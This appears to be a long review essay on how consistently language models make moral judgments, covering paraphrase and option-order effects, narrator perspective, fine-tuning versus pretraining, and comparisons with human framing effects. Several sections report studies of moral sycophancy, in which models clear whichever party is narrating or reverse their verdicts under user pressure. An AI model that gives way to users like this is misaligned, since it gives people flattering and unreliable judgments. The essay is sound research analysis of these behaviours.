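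However, a 99-point gap at a single price level may mean that the wording changes the verdict only in borderline cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, so its verdict switches at some price in between. If a paraphrase moves that switching point by one level, the recommendation rate at that level can jump from almost 0% to almost 100% while the rates at the other four levels stay the same.

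Five models scored at least 0.89 on the chemical spill and at most 0.36 on the fintech scenario. Across the nine models, scores correlate at −0.58 between the spill and fintech, 0.38 between the spill and smart-home, and −0.34 between fintech and smart-home. Nine models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero, but a strong general tendency to be steady would have made all three clearly positive. Fintech was the worst scenario for seven of the nine models, so part of the difference comes from the scenarios.

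Libert and colleagues report decisiveness scores (D) below 0.20 for six models on fintech, and conclude that the same prompt produces opposite verdicts about half the time. These scores can't establish that, because the formula averages over the paraphrases first. A model that always discloses the detail under two of the five paraphrases and never under the other three is consistent on every prompt, yet its average disclosure rate is 40% and its D is 0.04.

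A model could also be too steady. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the policy detail in nearly every run of the ambiguous fintech scenario, whatever the wording or the kind of data. It often still disclosed it when the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem on the same scenario. It chose the better option whenever there was one, but its choices were erratic when no option was better.

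Three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and Libert and colleagues present the scores as a demonstration of their method, not a ranking. The agents had to choose between two options at a single moment, so they could not ask a question or look for a third option. The rates might also have been different at other temperatures. These limits weaken the claim in the paper's title, that language-model agents lack "the prerequisites for coherent alignment", more than they weaken the finding that a good result in one scenario poorly predicts the result in the next.

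In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine mostly older models play repeated games in which the moral choice cost money. These models were also inconsistent across situations. In one game, the head of an AI company decides each month whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. Doing so wins the company 75% of new users if its competitor doesn't do the same. The average rate of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and no model behaved morally throughout. Much of the variation across situations may be reasonable, since the experimenters changed the facts as well as the presentation. For example, someone might honor a contract with an honest partner and stop once the partner cheats.

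### Refusals in a familiar scenario

For their temperature test, Libert and colleagues used the illegal stock tip scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2024. In an appendix, they varied the same scenario by changing the names of the AI, the company, its manager and the stock, as well as the formatting, the tool names and the wording, separately and in combination. They ran each variant 300 times on seven models.

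Llama 3.3 never used the tip under some company names and used it in 88.7% of runs under others. The rates of DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B varied by 49 to 71 points. Repeating an identical prompt 300 times changed the rate by only 3 to 10 points from one batch to the next. On average, changing the general wording had a much stronger effect than changing a single name, and the effect tended to grow with the amount of text changed. This may partly explain why full paraphrases moved verdicts so much here, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small surface edits flipped few.

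Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never used the insider tip in 27,000 perturbed runs. They may have a general disposition against insider trading that doesn't depend on how a case is presented. Or they may have learned in training to recognize this published scenario and refuse. Both explanations predict the same result, because every variant kept the same plot: a trader under pressure, a tip, and a chance to profit from it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to test the same principle in a different plot, for example one where a hospital administrator could profit from confidential information about a drug trial.

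Libert and colleagues wrote their three new scenarios partly to avoid this problem. On those scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, later versions of two of the steady models, had the two largest gaps between paraphrases in the table. This fits the recognition explanation but doesn't establish it. Insider trading is plainly against the rules, whereas the new dilemmas have two defensible answers, so a model might judge fraud consistently and still give inconsistent verdicts on a hard choice.

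### The same conflict told from both sides

A verdict may also depend on which party to a quarrel is asking. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum in which readers had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. Eleven models then had to either blame or clear the narrator of each version. On average, they cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

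Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy, meaning the model affirms whichever side the user is on. They argue that people would support only one side of such a conflict, whatever their values. But in one of the pairs, both verdicts can be reasonable. A 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the retelling, the mother went for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. A reader could think neither of them behaved badly, and with only two labels available, could express that view only by clearing both. The retelling also adds a fact in the mother's favor.

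The score also can't separate siding with the user from general leniency, since either would raise it. A model that answers at random clears both narrators in 25% of pairs, so the lowest rates are below chance, and a model that blames every narrator gets a perfect score of zero. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence on which matters more, because they also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. Leniency, or a tendency to accept whichever account the model reads, probably explains more of the result than siding with the user does.

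Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 of these pairs with four newer models. They used both the programming interface (API), through which developers and most researchers reach a model, and the chat website that the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | API | Chat website |
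|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Random disagreement explains little of this. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times on the websites, and 91.4% of the pairs got the same classification each time. Companies add instructions, filters and other features to their websites, but the experiment could not show which of these caused the difference. A model can therefore pass a test through the API and behave differently on the website. Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs.

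The API results also show no steady improvement between generations. From the earlier test to the later one, DeepSeek's rate rose from 65% to 82%, Claude's rose from 15% to 22%, and Gemini's fell from 15% to 11%, though the models differ in size as well as age. Where the experimenters could control reasoning, they had the four newer models use little or none. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week project by Wang, reports less of this behavior in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

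*Consistency Is Not Validity*, whose title describes the trained models as "decisive but pliable", also measures whether models side with the narrator.

### Verdicts under disagreement

When a model finds both narrators blameless, its verdict may have been unsteady from the start. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) therefore uses two turns. The model judges an image, then the user disagrees and asks again, and the experimenters compare the two verdicts. This design also needs a baseline for how often the verdict changes anyway, which experimenters can get by repeating the question without disagreeing.

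Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how often models change their answer when told, without reasons, that experts or most people favor the other option. They asked nine models, most of them from 2024, two-option questions, then repeated each question with such a claim added. On moral questions that the models had first answered correctly according to the benchmark, strong versions of the claim reversed 37.1% of the answers. The rates ranged from 10.4% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4o at 13.1%.

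The claims reversed 41.2% of the moral answers to which a model had initially given a probability above 0.9, compared with 19.3% of equally confident factual answers. Simply repeating the original prompt would change such an answer in fewer than one run in ten. This is a simple case of shallow stability, since low variation across repeated runs is weak evidence of how the model will respond to pressure.

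Kim and Flanigan also conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad, but their data support this less well. Claims that pointed towards the benchmark's answer reversed 36.8% of wrong moral answers, and misleading claims reversed almost the same share of right ones. Before any pressure, however, the models agreed with the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, which is chance level. If the benchmark's answers are unrelated to the models' own, sorting the questions into right and wrong splits them at random, and the two rates should be equal whether or not the models can tell good pressure from bad.

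Users who disagree usually give reasons, which makes a change of verdict harder to fault. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to place their view of 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma, reminded the model of its answer and added an argument for another position on the scale. The models moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards that position when it was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. The newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accommodated a wider range of views than the older ones but resisted views outside that range more sharply.

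Models also gave more weight to a position when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, even though the experimenters had made that answer up. In a third experiment, a model gave its verdict, read arguments from three other copies of itself and then answered again. The more capable models tended to keep their verdicts when a majority disagreed but changed them when all three did.

Kim and Flanigan, and Wang and Koch, applied the pressure in one step, but a real user can keep objecting. *FIGS* (2026) therefore tests sycophancy over several turns. It criticizes the parts of *ELEPHANT* that score single replies, because they count warmth towards the user as sycophancy even when the model doesn't give in, and cannot detect a model that slowly weakens an earlier judgment without reversing it.

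Wang and Koch also reworded about a fifth of their dilemmas in two ways without adding any argument. The most likely answer stayed the same under all three wordings in only 50% to 75% of these dilemmas, depending on the model and the test. Many of the shifts were probably small, because each model's ranking of the dilemmas along the scale hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.87.

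## Which changes of verdict are errors, and how people compare

A model that reverses its verdict because two options swapped places has made an error, but both verdicts may be sound if it changed its answer because the narrator admitted to having done the same thing last month. The flip rate counts both kinds of reversal equally, so a high rate is a fault only if many of the flips are errors.

### A test for error

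Some philosophers argue that framing effects make human moral intuitions untrustworthy, so philosophers have a test of this kind for people. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, says that a frame determines a judgment if changing only the frame would have led the person to make an inconsistent judgment. Someone who thinks it wrong to divert a runaway trolley is committed to the same judgment in every case with the same morally relevant features, including one told in a Scottish accent. If the accent would have led them to call it permissible, one of the two judgments must be false. The test doesn't show which one, but we can apply it without knowing the right answer.

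The test works because "wrong" and "permissible" contradict each other. Different choices don't always conflict in this way. If killing a kidnapper and refusing to kill him are both permissible, a model that chooses one today and the other tomorrow has not contradicted itself. Demaree-Cotton leaves out experiments that only asked people how they would act, because choosing an action is not the same as evaluating it. Many experiments on models, including MoralChoice, ask for a choice. If a model's choice changes in these experiments, that can show that something irrelevant determined it, but not that either choice was wrong.

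*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A competent model's verdict therefore depends only on the morally relevant features of a case. A model that picks the better option because it is listed first performs well on that question without being competent, and it will fail when the order changes. In a passage quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where a co-author works, Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

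People disagree about which features are relevant, however. On a strictly impartial view, a brother's life counts for no more than a stranger's, so a model that breaks a rule only for the brother is biased. On another common view, people owe their families more than they owe strangers, and the same model has recognized a duty. No experiment can settle that dispute. Besides deciding in advance which features to treat as irrelevant, experimenters can hold a model to its own principles. If a model denies that kinship should matter in such cases and then favors the brother, it is inconsistent on either view. (Its answer about kinship may also depend on the wording, so that question needs several versions too.)

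### Errors, disputed cases and legitimate updates

Changes of verdict caused by the order of the options are the clearest errors. An order assigned at random carries no information about the case, unlike the order in a conversation, where people sometimes put the option they favor first and a listener might reasonably take the hint. The labels that Oh and Demberg changed from "Case 1" to "(A)" carry no information about the case either. If such a change moves verdicts by more than the noise floor, something other than the case is affecting them.

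It is harder to say whether a verdict that changes with the narrator is an error. First-person narrators choose which facts to report, so a careful reader may discount their account, while a third-person version of the same events can sound like a neutral observer's report. The two versions can therefore give the reader different evidence even when their sentences match. Demaree-Cotton raises a similar doubt about experiments that replace "you" with a named stranger. People know a good deal about their own motives and abilities, and about how they would feel afterwards, but they know none of this about a stranger called Jim.

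That explanation does not fit all of her data. Her review includes a 2013 experiment by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich in which participants judged whether someone is morally obligated to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when the person was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying yes for "you" and 9% for "Jim". It is hard to see what inference about Jim would strengthen the obligation for one group and weaken it for the other.

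An experimenter can often resolve such a dispute by making both versions explicit about whatever readers are suspected of inferring. If the first-person and third-person stories both state that an independent witness confirmed every detail, readers have much less reason to distrust the first-person account. If the verdict still changes with the narrator, the framing is the more likely cause.

A narrator's confession to earlier outbursts is a legitimate reason to update a verdict, because it is evidence of a pattern of conduct. But it can move the verdict too far, and a flip rate does not measure whether the size of the change was reasonable.

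### Twenty-two models and three kinds of context

Most experiments on inconsistency vary details that the experimenters consider irrelevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) instead varied details that psychologists know to affect people's moral judgments. They started from the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios and kept those where exactly one of the two options broke a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not deceive". They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each scenario and reviewed these by hand. The resulting dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 scenarios and 585 variations.

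In one scenario, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent deaths and further crimes. The emotional variation adds a recording of the hostages' screams. In the relational variation, the hostages are "your family". In every version, the options are to kill the leader or refuse.

Sauter and Schirmer asked every question in MoralChoice's six forms, ten times each, which gave 60 answers per version. Averaging over them largely cancels the effects of option order and question form. They then calculated the contextual preference shift (CPS):

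CPS = P(breaks the rule, with context) − P(breaks the rule, without it)

If a model kills the leader in 12 of 60 runs of the original scenario and in 18 of 60 runs of the version with the screams, the shift is 0.30 − 0.20, or 10 percentage points.

Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 points on average. Models that rarely broke rules in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others. Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any scenario. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points.

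| Added context | 15 open-weight models | 7 closed models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | 11.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Vivid suffering | 5.8 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Family or friends affected | 4.8 | 6.3 | 12.2 |

Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models' verdicts, while family ties had the largest effect on people's. But chance could have produced the ranking for people, because the 95% intervals overlap, at 4 to 13 points for benefits, 4 to 18 for suffering and 5 to 19 for family. The instructions told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have favored emotion and family over calculation. Most participants were Europeans under 35. The models' averages come from a larger set of scenarios (108) than the averages for people.

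Sauter and Schirmer checked whether the scenarios that moved people most also moved each model most. The correlations were mostly weak, even for models that agreed fairly well with people on the original scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreeing with people on the original scenarios is largely separate from shifting on the same scenarios as people do. This may be true, but only about 33 people answered each version of a scenario, so the measured shift on one scenario could easily be off by 12 points, as much as the average effect. With data this noisy, even a model that matched people perfectly might show only a moderate correlation.

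Individual scenarios show larger differences. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's choices moderately but completely reversed some models' choices. In another, about a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the added context shifted people's choices a great deal and models' choices hardly at all. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training to follow instructions makes models treat the order as binding.

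Whether these shifts are errors depends on the variation. "Further crimes by the gang" is a new fact, and anyone who cares about consequences should give it some weight. The screams may be evidence of how badly the hostages are suffering, or they may only make known suffering more vivid. People who disagree about partiality will also disagree about whether the family variation should change the verdict. A 10-point shift in the same direction could therefore be a reasonable update in one scenario and a bias in another.

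The experiment also lacks a control for irrelevant changes, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. The consequentialist and emotional variations add ten words or more to scenarios of about 36 words. Without a version that adds a neutral sentence of the same length, we can't tell how much of the shift comes from the content. The family variation adds only a word or two, so length can hardly explain that shift. Without this control, the data also don't support the claim in an appendix that the models' sensitivity is "pattern-based mimicry" and not moral discernment, since either could have produced these shifts.

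Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much sensitivity is desirable. They think a legal system may need to follow the rules however vividly someone describes the suffering, while a personal assistant may need to take its user's relationships into account. A model that copied people's sensitivity would also copy their favoritism towards their own group.

### Why close cases flip most

Suppose a model scores every case from −3 (clearly wrong) to 3 (clearly permissible), and its verdict changes at 0. If the cases are spread evenly and a new framing adds 0.3 to every score, only the cases between −0.3 and 0 change verdict, which is 0.3 / 6 = 5% of the total. The framing raised the other 95% of scores by the same amount, but they stayed on the same side of 0.

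The flip rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of cases. If a researcher used only hard cases, between −1 and 1, the same framing would flip 0.3 / 2 = 15% of them. The flip rate can also fall because a model has become more decisive, even if framing shifts its judgments as much as before. If a later model spread the original cases evenly from −6 to 6, a shift of 0.3 would flip only 0.3 / 12 = 2.5% of them, and developers could mistake this for resistance to framing.

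A measure of strength would avoid that mistake. In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow argues that even if framing rarely changes which intuition a person has, it can change how strong the intuition is, and philosophers who rely on intuitions have to take that into account. For a model, the contextual preference shift partly captures such changes in strength, because it includes a move from 20% to 30% even though the likelier choice stays the same.

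As expected, Sauter and Schirmer found that models with more scenarios between 40% and 60% generally had more flips. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such scenarios and still reversed many choices when the prompt added emotional details or explicit benefits, so the context must have moved some of their choices a long way. If an irrelevant detail had the same effect, indecision about close calls would not explain it.

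Human framing effects also seem to depend on the case. Demaree-Cotton cites experiments in which the order of the cases changed judgments about diverting the trolley but not about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Outside ethics, framing has less effect on people with strong attitudes. She therefore expects people's judgments to be steadier on everyday moral questions than on trolley problems, but says researchers still need to confirm this.

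### Do moral ties make flips unavoidable?

Some close cases may be close because neither option is morally better. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people can disagree. This suggests an argument that some flips will never go away. If the reasons on both sides balance and the model still has to choose, something other than a moral reason must decide, such as the order of the options, a choice of word or a random number. Better moral judgment would not prevent these flips, since the model has already judged correctly that neither option is better.

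Many hard choices stay hard when one option improves slightly. Someone torn between caring for a sick parent and taking a job that would help hundreds of people is usually still torn if the job helps one more person. If moral reasons worked like weights on a scale, the smallest extra benefit would break a tie, so ties would be rare. But if neither option is better even after a small improvement to one, ties in this looser sense could cover a wide range of cases.

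Even so, a tie explains only why a forced choice needs some tiebreaker, and that tiebreaker need not be the wording. A model that effectively tossed a fair coin would often give inconsistent verdicts, but it would choose each option half the time under every framing, so its framing sensitivity would be zero. A tie therefore does not explain why a model favors one option under one wording and the other option under another.

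When the reasons are tied, a model can also answer that either choice is defensible, and it can give that verdict under every wording. If someone still needs a choice, the model can follow one policy, such as not breaking a rule when the reasons balance. The policy has to refer to the content of the options, because "choose whatever comes first" would bring back the order effect. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, 19 of the 22 models already tended to keep the rule, with a median probability of breaking it below one half.

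Reporting ties does not remove every flip, because ties still need cutoffs. Suppose the model in the earlier example reports a tie for every score between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding 0.3 to all scores now moves 5% of cases from "wrong" to "tie" and another 5% from "tie" to "permissible". The flip rate has doubled to 10%, but no verdict has changed from "wrong" to "permissible". This may partly explain why "no one is at fault" and "everyone is at fault" were the least stable verdicts in the Reddit experiment, since a middle verdict can change in either direction.

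Few researchers have tested whether models handle ties well. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, the researchers compared verdicts with a reference answer, which assumes that there is one. They measured consistency in 28, and in just 10 they checked whether a verdict fell within a reasonable range.

### How often framing changes people's judgments

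People's moral judgments also change with wording and order. According to Demaree-Cotton, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found more support for diverting a trolley when they described the act as saving five people than when they described it as killing one, even though all participants knew that five would live and one would die.

Expertise offers only limited protection. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside academia. Two of their pairs of dilemmas, called Oxygen and Vest, contrasted an act with an omission. Demaree-Cotton reports how many people judged the act and the omission morally equal, depending on which came first:

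| Respondents | Oxygen, act first | Oxygen, omission first | Vest, act first | Vest, omission first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside academia | 21% | 37% | 44% | 33% |
| Academics in other fields | 18% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| Philosophers | 17% | 29% | 38% | 25% |
| Philosophers with a PhD in ethics | 20% | 29% | 38% | 17% |

The nine-point difference among the ethics specialists on Oxygen was not statistically significant, but on Vest they had the largest difference of any group. Order also affected whether philosophers agreed with the general principle that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Agreement was 62% when cases of killing as a side effect came first and 46% when cases of killing as a means came first. A reader can learn something relevant from an earlier case, which would make a change of mind reasonable, but both groups had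 read the same cases before they judged the principle.

Demaree-Cotton used these and similar experiments to estimate how often a frame determines a judgment. In a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man selling a car lies about its defects. Among participants who first read the version with a stranger as the buyer, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse than lying to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She infers that the order determined the judgment of 22% of people and left the other 78% unaffected. Across the experiments with a significant effect, the unaffected share averaged about 80%. She thinks this is probably high enough to give an intuition some initial credibility, though she admits that her own intuition about the threshold is weak.

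The 80% figure has errors in both directions. Leaving out experiments that found no significant effect makes people look more susceptible to framing, while the subtraction makes them look less so, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in averages of models' verdicts. With rates of 88% and 66%, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have answered differently under the other order. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021) that, for this reason among others, experiments with separate groups cannot give an accurate estimate. They tested the same people under both framings for four types of framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence that moral judgments are unreliable. A weakness of this design is that people who remember their first answer may repeat it to appear consistent.

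These figures don't show whether people or models are more sensitive to framing. Demaree-Cotton's average of about 20% for people is a net difference between groups, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 24.3% for models under changes of viewpoint counts every individual flip, including random ones. A fair comparison would give people and models the same cases under the same framings and calculate the same measure for both.

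### From "people do it too" to "models always will"

Language models learn from text written by people, who are sensitive to framing, so one might expect models always to be sensitive to it too. The evidence for framing effects in people still looks solid. Knobe's *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (2025) contrasts them with priming effects, the supposed influence of subtle cues on later behavior. Many famous priming results failed when other researchers repeated the experiments.

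Models and people can change their verdicts for different reasons, so their similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause, and even weaker evidence that the cause is permanent. Many of the human results depend on remembering an earlier case, which a model in a new conversation cannot do. Mistral-7B chose the same label whichever outcome the label referred to, and nothing in the human experiments resembles this. Effects can also differ in size. Sauter and Schirmer cite work by Cheung and colleagues that found stronger cognitive biases in models than in people.

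Even a bias that models learned from people need not last. A developer can run a model on both versions of a case in separate conversations, compare the verdicts and change the model when they disagree. This can't be done with people, who remember the first version and can't be corrected on a million pairs of cases. Philosophers with doctorates in ethics still showed order effects, which is evidence that knowledge of ethics is not enough to prevent them. But a doctorate doesn't involve judging thousands of cases in both orders and being corrected whenever the answers differ, so these results are weak evidence about what that kind of training could achieve.

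## Which stage of training produces the biases

If models pick up their framing effects from human writing, the effects should already be present at the end of pretraining, before a developer turns the model into an assistant. If they appear only afterwards, post-training creates them or brings them out. The difference matters in practice because a developer can repeat post-training on an existing model with different examples, but changing the pretraining data means building a new model, and pretraining is usually by far the more expensive stage. Two groups of researchers have run experiments to find where such biases originate, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

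### Omission bias and the tendency to answer "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas to compare them directly. In the first of their four studies, a representative US sample of 285 people and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. Some were collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the greater good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The rest were moral dilemmas, where following a moral rule conflicts with getting the best result. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

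The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they had a stronger omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. They usually endorsed inaction, and according to Dolan they did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so a general respect for rules cannot explain this pattern.

The second study, with 474 participants, found the same omission bias and also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no". The third, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model biased toward "no" gives that answer both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call, so its advice depends on which question you ask.

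404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on the Reddit dilemmas, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

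Only the tendency to answer "no" is clearly a framing effect. An experimenter has to change the situation to test for omission bias. In one version you must leave a call to help your roommate, and in another the call hasn't started and you only have to stay where you are. Many moral theories treat doing harm as worse than allowing it, so a model that always favors inaction can still be consistent.

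### A model before and after fine-tuning

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. Dolan reports that they used three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only been pretrained, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which was trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. The chatbot version had strong omission and yes-no biases, and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

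Centaur is also a fine-tuned model, and its results suggest that something specific to chatbot training produces these biases, rather than fine-tuning in general. But chatbot training includes example answers, people's ratings of answers and lessons in refusing harmful requests, and comparing the finished chatbot with its starting point cannot separate their effects. Maier told Dolan that relying on people's ratings is not enough to detect or avoid such biases. That seems right, since a rater who sees a sensible "no" to one question usually doesn't see the model's "no" to the opposite question.

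The evidence about which training stage produces the biases comes from one family of models. The same stage may be responsible in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which had the same biases, but this is an inference because outsiders cannot test the pretrained versions of those models.

The absence of a bias in a pretrained model is also hard to interpret, because the model has not yet learned to answer questions as an assistant does. If it answered at random, it would show neither bias, so a score of zero doesn't mean that post-training made a consistent model inconsistent.

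### Swapping the instruction data

An earlier experiment also pointed to fine-tuning. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested pretrained models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families, and their fine-tuned versions, for three biases known from psychology. Two of these, the certainty effect and belief bias, were stronger after fine-tuning in every family. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a gamble worth more on average, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, even when asked only whether the conclusion follows.

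Results were mixed for the third bias, the decoy effect, which is a shift towards one option after the experimenter adds a clearly worse version of it. With expensive products as the target, the GPT-3 family's score rose from −0.15 before fine-tuning to −0.02 in its last version. The 2023 paper counts this as more bias because a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction from the human one, but the decoy influenced the fine-tuned model less.

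Another weakness of the comparison is that the experimenters measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the fine-tuned models' answers from the generated text. The pretrained models often replied with more questions, so for those the experimenters checked which of a fixed set of answers the model gave the highest probability. Some of the measured difference may come from this change of method.

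Two years later, three of the four researchers came to a different conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They began with two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each with its own published instruction dataset. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks, and each example is a single question and answer. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

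They first fine-tuned each model on its own data three times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance features of training such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases, including the framing effect, by comparing a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts that contained a biasing element. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. The biases averaged over the three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned model, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Anyone comparing a single pair of training runs could therefore easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the data.

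Next came the swap. The experimenters also fine-tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each, to see whether a model's biases would follow its new instruction data or stay with the pretrained model. They represented each model as a list of its bias scores and measured the distances between the lists. If a is a model's average distance to others in its own group, and b its average distance to the other group, its silhouette score is

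(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. It averaged 0.104 when the experimenters grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. In a finer comparison, with separate scores for each scenario, an algorithm sorted the models into two groups without data on their training, and the groups matched the models' pretraining with two exceptions.

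Pretraining clearly mattered more than the choice between these two instruction datasets, but the groups still overlapped a great deal, with a silhouette score of 0.104. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer on average than models with different pretraining (a distance of 1.183 versus 1.327), while sharing instruction data made models about 4% closer. Chance differences between seeds add to all these distances and blur the groups, so the true influence of pretraining may be larger. But the figures don't establish that pretraining determines most of a model's bias pattern.

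OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so size or architecture could have contributed to the effect attributed to pretraining. A second comparison partly avoids this problem by using Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have similar designs. Other developers had already fine-tuned both on Tulu-2 and on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the resulting models also grouped by pretraining. This comparison also helps address a doubt about the main experiment, which used LoRA. That method saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, so it might leave more of the pretrained model intact. The developers of the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral versions had trained all the weights.

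### How both findings can be true

Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, whereas Itzhak and colleagues mainly compared models that had all been fine-tuned. The scores of the original OLMo and T5 models show how the two comparisons can lead to different answers. A positive score means a bias in the same direction as humans', and belief bias is scored separately for valid and invalid arguments.

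| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning made the biases visible, but the pretrained model largely determined their direction. All six scores moved further from zero after fine-tuning, which is why a before-and-after comparison makes fine-tuning look like the cause. For the first two biases, OLMo's scores became negative and T5's positive, and most of the models kept those directions after the swap.

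A formula from a study of newer models suggests one way this could happen. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, models the probability that a model endorses an option as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to 1, which Huang estimated separately, using numerical ratings. The framing shifts the stance by m in one direction or the other. The last parameter, s, is small if the model is decisive, meaning a slight lean makes its answer nearly certain.

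On a dilemma where the model leans neither way (θ = 0), two framings might shift its stance by 0.2 in opposite directions. If s is 0.9, the model endorses the option 56% of the time under one framing and 44% under the other. If s is 0.1, the rates are 88% and 12%. The shifts in stance are the same in both cases, but the gap in verdicts is 11 points in the first and 76 in the second. These values of s are realistic, since Huang's estimates for current models run from 0.03 to 0.95.

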